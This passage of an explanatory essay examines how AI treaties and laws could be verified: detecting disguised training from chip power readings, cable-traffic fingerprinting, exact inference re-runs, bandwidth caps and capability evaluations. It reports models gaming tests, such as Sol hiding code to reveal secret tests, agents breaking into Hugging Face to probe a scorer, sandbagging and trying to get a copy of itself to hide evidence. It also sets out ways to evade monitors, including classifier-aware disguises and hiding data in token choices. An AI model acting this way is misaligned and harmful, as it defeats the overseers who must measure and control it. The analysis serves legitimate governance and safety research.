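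If two layers each miss a fifth of violations, and their misses are unrelated, only one violation in 25 gets past both. But the technical layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors would probably both rely on secured clusters for analysis, so an attacker who compromised those clusters would weaken both layers at once.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that operators could get round the three technical layers until research advances substantially. Their study also covers only computing on thousands of chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, so a system that met the study's standard could still miss a smaller run that exceeded that limit.

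### Recognising training by its power use

Most experiments so far test only whether a given chip is training a model at all. Training has physical features that are hard to remove. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it in inference, so it uses roughly three times the energy. Memory speed also limits the weight update at the end of each training step, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

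Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected nine readings a second from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else. In each of five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on the disguises that had worked. In the last round, they designed disguises using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. One disguise ran a copy of the classifier alongside the hidden training and switched to other work whenever the copy's output suggested training. Disguises of this kind evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time.

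An operator who controls the software could report false readings, and so might not bother with disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an H200, a later version of the H100. They recorded its current 10 million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and then tried four disguises. In the one that was hardest to detect, the operator trained only a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and scattered the training steps among long stretches of ordinary inference.

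Both of these classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work, so a new disguise may defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an H200 doing only the work its operator had declared, and flagged anything that looked different. His detector was given no examples of AI training before the test.

The table compares how well these methods recognised training. Only Rahman and Tajdari tested an evader who had studied the detector.

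| Study | Overall result | Disguises the detector had not seen | Evader who had studied the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 59–100% detected | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | at least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | not tested |
| Kimpson | at least 99.9% of training detected | at least 99.9% detected | not tested |

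Kimpson reported the best figures, but on an easier test. He used one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector. A commercial data centre runs many models and changes its software often, and each change could require a new recording.

Someone could also tamper with the recordings. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of them, the detector raised constant alarms, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Corrupting the recordings was more dangerous because it caused no extra alarms. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using about 28 minutes of permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the detector no longer caught training that ran alongside inference without pauses. Testing the detector with openly declared training did not expose the problem, because it still recognised that kind of training.

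Of these studies, Rahman and Tajdari's test of an evader who has studied the detector comes closest to the case of a hostile state. Even a 43% chance of detection on each check would only slightly more than double the number of checks needed. But that figure is an average over many attempts, and a determined operator would reuse only the disguises that worked. The result also depends on nobody being able to falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari think ensuring this would take secure firmware, signed data and protected monitoring software, none of which their experiment included.

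The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time. Large runs may also be harder to hide than small ones, because the chips have to exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips, even with disguises their classifier had not seen. However, their largest test used eight chips, and a run relevant to a treaty might use thousands.

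False alarms would be a serious burden at that scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many connected chips raised them together, but nobody has yet shown how well that works.

An outside probe can also reveal too much. Other researchers have used similar signals to recover a model's design and weights, so an operator might reasonably see the inspector's probe as a tool for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second. A treaty could therefore specify a probe that takes measurements much less often, which would probably reveal less.

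### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Power measurements would miss an important part of reinforcement learning: generating attempts at a task, which may take most of the computation. A chip that only generates attempts is performing inference, so a detector that looks for weight updates would not flag it. To catch this training, inspectors need to know whether the inference served customers, as the operator claims.

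*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the original data. The inspector could later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secured facility. There, a computer would check whether the declared jobs produced that traffic, without showing the data to the inspector.

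Neither side would have to trust the other's equipment. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let each side watch what the other's processors send. A device would delay messages to fit a fixed schedule and overwrite their spare fields, because an operator could otherwise hide information in the timing or the unused space. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers that fill those fields, so neither could use them to send a signal.

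The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The scheme assumes that the building has no other link to the outside, but they note that an operator might try to send signals by radio, through power lines or even through heat.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Language models usually choose at random among several likely next words, and an operator could steer these choices to spell out a hidden message. Even if the verifier re-runs the answers, small rounding differences would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full output could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would need about 46 days.

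The recorder is designed to stop the results of forbidden training from leaving the data centre, so even a perfect one would not prevent the training itself. Containing the results might be enough for a rule about who may deploy a model, but not for MIRI's ban, which aims to prevent dangerous systems from existing at all, even inside a sealed building.

### Repeating inference exactly

Stopping leaks through the answers depends on how exactly a verifier can repeat the original computation. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips divide long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers when it is run again.

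One response is to measure how much noise is normal and tolerate that amount. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues fixed the random choices in advance and compared a provider's answers with their own re-run. Within 300 tokens, they could detect almost perfectly whether the provider had switched to a cheaper version of the model with heavily rounded weights. This check suits a customer who suspects a provider of degrading the service to save money, but a patient operator could still hide something within the permitted noise.

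Naci Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the noise isn't random. He ran several models on standard software and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever he kept five things the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divides the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

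The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Four of the five facts seldom change while a service is running, so an operator would mainly need to record one extra number per step, the batch size. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types on an ordinary processor. In one test on a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched, which suggests an inspector would not need the same chips as the operator.

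Rounding errors can provide evidence of hidden work when a computation is repeated exactly. If an operator secretly adds forbidden requests to a batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. However, when the model was writing an answer, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, though this became rarer as the text grew longer. When it was only reading a prompt, batch size stopped making any difference above about 4,000 tokens.

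The sampling formula applies here too. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its answers, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many answers the site produces. Cankaya estimates that a daily check of that size would need very little hardware compared with the data centre under inspection: about three server processors for typical requests, or at least 30 including the work of imitating a chip.

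Developers could instead use software that gives the same result for any batch size, but sources disagree about how much this slows the chips. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20% for software from the company Thinking Machines Lab. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for the company's first version and about 34% after another team improved it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims very little loss for its own software. Using such software would also prevent inspectors from working out the batch size from the answers.

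Cryptography could in principle prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but it remains slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single recorded inference with a 70-billion-parameter model took 13.9 hours. Nearly all of that time went into producing a version of the computation that the method could prove. Generating the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds, but the proof covered only a sample of the computation.

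All of these results concern inference. Training more often uses software that adds numbers in the order they arrive, so Cankaya's method does not yet make the re-runs in Shavit's protocol exact. DeepSeek reports using more predictable software in training, which suggests that the obstacle is an engineering problem. For now, a verifier who re-runs training must accept approximate matches, which a forger can exploit.

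### Slowing the links between chips

Regulators could also make training impractical instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart considered using network equipment to limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would slow large training runs far more than inference.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose each server holds eight chips and a full copy of the model, and a regulator limits its outside connection to 1 gigabit per second. If the server produces 2,000 tokens a second per chip and sends each token in a message of about 200 bytes, inference uses less than 3% of that limit.

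During training, the servers must combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step. With 16-bit numbers, each server sends about 40 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes. If each step covers 4 million tokens, the run has about 4.3 million steps, and communication alone would take 43 years.

That protection depends on how often the servers communicate. If each server could train separately for 500 steps before combining results, the same exchanges would take about a month. Distributed training already reduces communication this way, usually with some loss of efficiency, so better algorithms could steadily weaken the limit. For models that don't fit on one server, regulators would also have to draw the boundary around a larger group of chips, which can do more training without communicating across it.

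Reinforcement learning offers another way round the limit. Servers with slow connections could generate attempts at tasks, label them as customer traffic and send them to a small cluster that updates the model. The attempts are only text, so they need little bandwidth. One weak point of this method is that the updated weights then have to travel back to the servers, and at 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes more than two hours to arrive.

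*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests three measures against this kind of evasion:

- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes, so that new weights never finish arriving
- requiring proofs that account for more than 95% of a site's computation
- re-running outputs closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden data

The essay argues that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its untested guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them, unless AI systems greatly speed up the research. Even a year's delay could be useful if governments used it to build stronger checks.

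### Which rules need workload checks

Governments could order a complete shutdown without any of these methods. They need the methods to enforce a milder rule that lets existing AI services continue but forbids or licenses large training runs. Licences depend especially on workload checks, because someone has to confirm that the training run on the chips is the one described in the licence application.

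None of these checks requires progress in alignment. Updating the weights changes a chip's power use whatever the model has learned, and a verifier can repeat a model's arithmetic just as exactly if the model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat the properties of the declared model as a separate matter. A re-run can prove that a developer tested the right model and reported the true score, but it cannot show whether the model could have scored higher.

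## Evaluations that trigger legal duties

Governments limit compute because they can count it, but they fear what the finished model might do. A law could address that fear more directly by attaching duties to the results of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Inspectors would then have to trust the test results as well as the chip records.

For a test result to trigger a legal duty, lawmakers have to specify a capability, a test for it, a pass mark and the duty itself. Suppose a law names the ability to break into well-protected computers without human help. The test might use 20 recently discovered software flaws, the pass mark might be working attacks on at least ten of them, and the duty might be to keep the model off the market until its developer has added safeguards. The law would then treat a model as dangerous if it exploited 11 of the flaws but not if it exploited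 nine. Most of the technical difficulty is in making the test measure the capability, because regulators care about real targets and the test covers only 20 flaws.

### Capabilities in European law

The wording of the EU's AI Act comes close to tying legal duties to evaluation results. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which developers and regulators are to evaluate with suitable tools, including benchmarks. But the article names no benchmark or score, and the only number it gives is a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

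The Commission can add benchmarks later. Recital 111 of the Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) says they should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. This standard is hard to meet because many benchmarks can show that one model is better than another without showing whether either is dangerous.

Capability evidence already matters when a developer contests the classification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the classification stands unless the developer substantiates its case. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer has to base that case on the model's capabilities. A low test score can therefore relieve a company of legal duties, which gives it a reason not to test its model thoroughly.

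The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act, gives more detail. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of the code covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests. Developers therefore decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they have to justify that decision to regulators.

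The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to explore official thresholds based on capabilities. They had assumed that the chapter's rules would apply to between five and 15 companies, and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission demand every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, when the Commission itself evaluates a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market while it investigates. Such an order requires both preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law and a risk of serious damage, so a test score alone would not be enough.

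### Published frameworks and audits in American states

California's SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Large developers must write, publish and implement a framework for their frontier models, according to a summary of the bill published by CalMatters. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses those thresholds (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. New York and Illinois have adopted the same basic template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

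Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028 to examine their compliance with its AI safety law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and that penalties under the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

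A compliance audit can show whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but it is less likely to show whether the tests were any good. A developer that promised little could pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

### OpenAI's own threshold

Some developers' thresholds are much more specific than the law's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in some area of risk, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

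A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance beyond a general goal, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks that exploit them, or plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on the unreleased model Astra, that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had reached the level before.

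OpenAI's evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. When experts then gave it a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, Astra found unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web file. The expert tests are the most convincing evidence because they resemble what the threshold describes.

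Even so, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and people had to decide whether Astra's results amounted to that because no score settled it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, and a group of its own leaders oversees the process. The company accepted delays, so the threshold had some force, but this case was fairly clear and is little evidence of how OpenAI would judge a borderline one.

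| Rules | Who chooses the test and pass mark | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | no test named; more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption | notification, testing and risk reduction |
| EU Code of Practice | the developer, within official criteria | no release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | the developer | the developer must publish and follow its framework |
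| Illinois's SB 315 | the developer | as in California, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |

Under California's duty to implement a published framework, a company that ignored its own threshold could now be breaking the law, although the state can hold it only to the promises it chose to make.

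### Whether the tested model is the right one

A company can sell the same model in several versions. The public version may refuse dangerous requests that another version answers, so a test of the public version can measure the safeguards instead of the model's ability. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra came from a configuration for approved defenders, not the default one.

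Developers keep training their models, so an inspector who has the right version today may have the wrong one next month. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the weights and code in the test match those the developer trains or deploys. A fingerprint of the weights would reveal any change to them, and a trusted execution environment could run the test without showing the weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer. Scher and Thiergart expect minimal versions of this soon, although their doubts about the security of current chips apply here too.

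Test questions also need protection, because a developer that records them could train its next model on the answers. The EU's July regulation therefore allows the Commission to have a developer's logging switched off during an evaluation, and the Code of Practice forbids signatories to store or analyse outside testers' inputs without permission.

Outside testers currently depend on what developers agree to give them. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. In exchange, METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI review its report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential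 information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The Commission has tried to avoid this dependence. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with that or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. This makes sense, but it could make it harder to appoint the most experienced testers, who often gained their experience by working with the companies.

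### Drawing out a model's full ability

Testers can easily miss some of a model's abilities. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving the instructions, giving it suitable software tools, letting it reason for longer or training it briefly on similar tasks. Without good elicitation, a low score may reflect the testers' lack of skill more than the limits of the model.

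The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a model's score. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. A law that sets a pass mark of 50% would therefore need to specify how many attempts the model gets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the EU's Code of Practice, gives the best-of-five method as one example of what developers report.

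The number of attempts a test should allow depends on who might misuse the model. Someone who can easily check whether an attack works can try hundreds of times, while someone making a biological weapon may get few chances. The Code of Practice therefore requires testers to match the skill of likely misusers and the tools that ordinary users will have. It also requires enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the model's score. For most risks, it suggests at least 20 working days of testing.

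Elicitation also improves after a test. Because a little post-training can raise a score sharply, a model that scores just below a legal threshold at release could exceed it once users have trained it further or built better tools around it. The safety margins in the Code of Practice are meant to allow for this, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how large they should be.

### Scores near the top, and models that cheat

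A test can't distinguish between models that get every question right. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed that it could write attacks for the flaws in the test, but a model twice as capable would have scored the same. This matters little if the legal pass mark is 50%, but more if regulators want to know how far a model is from the next tier, as the Code of Practice requires.

A model can also get a perfect score by recalling material from its training. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the ExploitBench material, so it built its test from more recent vulnerabilities. Regulators would have to keep updating their tests in the same way, so a law that specified one fixed test would soon be out of date.

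GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on scoring. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, Sol hid code in its draft answers to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

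METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

If a law imposed duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why that method's interval is so wide.

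The scoring method should depend on what the law is meant to prevent. A model that steals the answer shouldn't get credit if the law concerns software development, but breaking into the scoring system demonstrates the relevant skill if the law concerns cyberattacks. A legal test would need to specify the method in advance, or developers would argue for whichever one suited them.

METR considered none of its figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the High level for AI self-improvement. These judgements are reasonable, but a court reviewing a fine or a ban might expect stronger evidence than a trend and the developer's own numbers.

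### Models that recognise a test

A model might also perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer could cause this by training the model to fail dangerous-looking questions unless someone enters a password. A government trying to evade a treaty might do this, and the model would be doing what its developer wanted. A misaligned model might underperform without being told to, if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

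A model can do this selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Neither finding shows that a model lowered its score, since a model that recognises a test may try harder instead. But both weaken the assumption that a model will behave the same way after the test. Such measurements also include only the awareness that researchers detect.

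Models can also try to find out how a test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents were trying to succeed, but an agent that understands the scorer could also use that knowledge to lower its score and hide an ability. The attack also showed that testing for dangerous abilities can cause harm, so mandatory testing would need strict rules on containment.

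OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems, given the opportunity, instead of doing the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the improvement may be real, but a model that had become better at recognising traps could produce the same result. METR had raised this problem in June, before OpenAI published the Astra results. It found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already given some cause for concern,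 as OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

This means that both good and bad behaviour can be a reason for testers to worry. METR doesn't think an ordinary test before release can resolve this problem. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check whether training was making models safer or only harder to catch. METR also credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought. If a company penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model might keep the intentions and stop writing them down.

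### Why a failed test proves less than a success

If a model writes a working attack on a protected system, it can write such attacks, unless the testers gave it unrealistic help or it had memorized the answer. The testers can check for both. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have deliberately underperformed.

The difference can be calculated. Let p be the probability before the test that the model has the ability, s the chance that the test reveals the ability if it exists, and f the chance of a false success. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is:

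p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table starts from a probability of 30% and assumes that 1% of incapable models appear to succeed.

| Chance that the test reveals a real ability | Probability of the ability after a success | Probability of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 4% |
| 50% | 96% | 18% |
| 10% | 81% | 28% |

A success is strong evidence even when the test is poor, but a failure is useful only if the test is good. With the worst of these tests, a failure hardly changes the original estimate. Sandbagging is a serious problem because it lowers s by an unknown amount.

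Small samples add to the problem even if the model performs as well as it can. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about five attempts.

Researchers can try to measure s by training a model to hide a known ability and asking testers to find it. The Code of Practice lists such deliberately flawed models among its methods of evaluation. As with the disguised training runs in the last section, testers who find the planted abilities may still miss one that arose in another way. Testers can also train a model directly on the task, which should bring out an ability it was concealing. If the model still fails, it is somewhat more likely to lack the ability, but the training might have been too weak or the model might have resisted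 it.

These limits affect what kind of law a government can write. A law could ban the release of any model that demonstrates a dangerous ability, and regulators could enforce it with existing tests. It would miss some dangerous models but seldom restrict a harmless one. A law that permitted the release of any model that didn't demonstrate the ability in testing would be much less safe, because it would treat this weaker evidence as proof that the model lacks the ability.

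### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Regulators can require a developer to prove that a model is not dangerous, rather than having to prove that it is, and refuse permission if the evidence is poor. The AI Act already does this for systemic risk by requiring a developer above the compute threshold to justify an exemption. OpenAI applied the same principle to itself in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out a Critical ability. Confirming the designation took 25 days, and the stricter controls were already in place by then.

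This is a good answer to the uncertainty because it makes doubt count against the company that wants to build the model, and it gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. In principle, a government could run such a system with no progress in alignment, since it would refuse permission to every developer if nobody could rule out sandbagging.

The system might then refuse every advanced model, including many safe ones, which would make it a ban on all training above the compute filter. Supporters of MIRI's draft might accept that outcome, but a government that had promised to license safe models would face strong pressure to approve some anyway. It would then have to decide how much evidence was enough, and so would again face the problem of judging a failed test.

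Even if the burden shifts, a test may still come too late, after a dangerous model already exists. Tests at intermediate stages of training could help, unless a model gains a dangerous ability between two of them. The Code of Practice provides for lighter tests at set points during development, but signatories choose those points.

### What better tests need from alignment research

Without capability evaluations, governments could still enforce a fixed compute limit, but they could not sensibly exempt harmless models above it or catch dangerous ones below it. Licensing would be affected most, because regulators have to judge each model individually. Reuel and colleagues list reliable evaluations and ways to verify a model's properties as open problems in technical AI governance.

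Much of this work has little to do with alignment. Engineers can build harder tests, keep the questions secret and confirm that a developer supplied the right weights, whatever the model's aims are. They can also show that a model succeeds at something dangerous without explaining why it tried.

To rule out deliberate underperformance, testers need to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, whether its internal workings reveal abilities that it doesn't show, and whether it behaves the same way when it detects no sign of being watched. Alignment researchers study the same questions, because a developer that wants a trustworthy model also has to detect one that only appears trustworthy.

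Detecting that a model is hiding an ability is a narrower task than giving it the right goals, and a regulator that detected this could refuse a licence without knowing how to fix the model. Pessimists about alignment can therefore support this research without expecting anyone to build a safe superintelligence. But some of their reasons for pessimism also apply to detection. If nobody can confidently interpret the numbers inside a model, as Scher and colleagues argue, then nobody can yet use those numbers to certify that a model failed a test because it lacked the ability.

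## What inspectors and informants can do without new technology

Many of the tools for monitoring chips and workloads are unfinished, so a government that wanted a ban next year would have to manage largely without them. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the verification methods they studied to need years of development, but they conclude that greater access can often make up for the missing technology. For example, inspectors can check a chip's location in person when it can't be verified remotely.

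*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by how ready the technology is. Inspections of data centres, tracking of chip shipments, whistleblower programmes, espionage and the shutdown of chip factories got the top grade, which means that no technological hurdle remains. Chips that report their location or limit their own use got the lowest grade, which already looks too low for location checks, given the later demonstration on H100s. The grades cover only technology, not whether a government would let a rival's inspectors in.

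### Sending people instead

The table shows how people could stand in for unfinished technology, and at what price.

| What a verifier wants to know | Unfinished technology | What people could do now | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips still in place? | chips that securely prove their location | count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras | a rival's inspectors enter data centres |
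| Did the test use the right model? | trusted execution environments that can resist a state | watch the developers run the test, with access to the code | inspectors may learn how the model works |
| Are the chips training a forbidden model? | reliable workload checks | read the operator's code, or switch the chips off | exposed secrets or lost services |
| Does a secret project exist? | sensors that can find small sites | protect informants, interview staff, spy | false accusations and loss of privacy |

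Counting chips by hand is practical because inspectors can check a random sample. An owner would need 32 H100s to break MIRI's limit within a year. If the owner had removed that many from a site with 10,000, inspectors who checked about 900 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of noticing. Cameras and guarded exits would cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart think the alternative, chips with secure location features, is at least two years away.

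Informants need even less equipment. In a summary of its 2026 papers, MIRI calls whistleblower protection "easy to implement" and says it needs no technical research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the paper behind that remark, lists 28 measures and puts whistleblower programmes first among those for finding covert projects. It suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

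Money may not be enough for someone who reports a secret state project, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Scher and Thiergart want reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Building them is also technical work, though it has little to do with AI.

Inspectors can also investigate broader questions through informants and interviews than through instruments. A power meter may show that a chip is training a model, but an engineer can explain what the model is for and whether the company has kept a vaguely worded promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lets inspectors question staff at a facility. Protecting the witness is the hard part. Scher suggests that the witness's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government with one of its officials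 in the room. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral places and guarantees of safety, which seems better.

### Switching the chips off

The fallback in MIRI's draft is to switch the chips off, which works whatever code the operator runs. Inspectors would also have to make sure the chips stay in place, since an owner could otherwise move them to a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart see shutdown as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because by then AI systems may be supporting critical services or producing great economic value.

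It also works only while the dangerous system stays in data centres. Barnett and colleagues think shutting those down would be fairly straightforward, but they doubt that anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread across personal computers.

Governments could also close the chip factories. Rival states could verify the closures independently from satellite images and electricity use, because advanced factories are large and there are only dozens of them. Barnett and colleagues suggest that stopping production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if nobody governed existing chips or restricted research.

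That seems too optimistic. They cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, existing chips could do nine times as much after the same two years. Closing the factories would stop the growth in hardware, but millions of chips would still be in use and algorithms would keep improving.

### A crude ban and a selective one

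A government could therefore enforce a crude ban on AI training with little new technology, by counting chips, shutting sites and posting inspectors. A selective ban would forbid only large training runs and let AI services and scientific computing continue. Governments could check compliance either by having people read code and monitor computing jobs or by using instruments that engineers are still developing. Nobody has run any of these regimes, so the comparison below rests on judgement.

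| | Crude ban | Selective ban checked by people | Selective ban checked by instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research | very little | some | years of work |
| Cost of checking | low | high, with skilled inspectors at every large site | high to develop, probably lower to run |
| Lost benefits | most services and science that use AI chips | delays, and some useful training | some useful training |
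| Intrusion | inspectors count chips and confirm they are off | inspectors stay on site and read code | devices monitor chips, power or cables |
| Secrets exposed | number and location of chips | code, data and possibly military work | whatever the instruments leak |

New research does most to improve the selective ban and less to make a ban possible at all. Without new research, governments can keep AI services running only if they accept unreliable checks or let inspectors see secrets. The research could let them keep more of the benefits while revealing less.

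Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read an operator's code once, while recording the power use that a power monitor like Kimpson's would treat as normal. If researchers could make this reliable, a single review would replace permanent access to the code.

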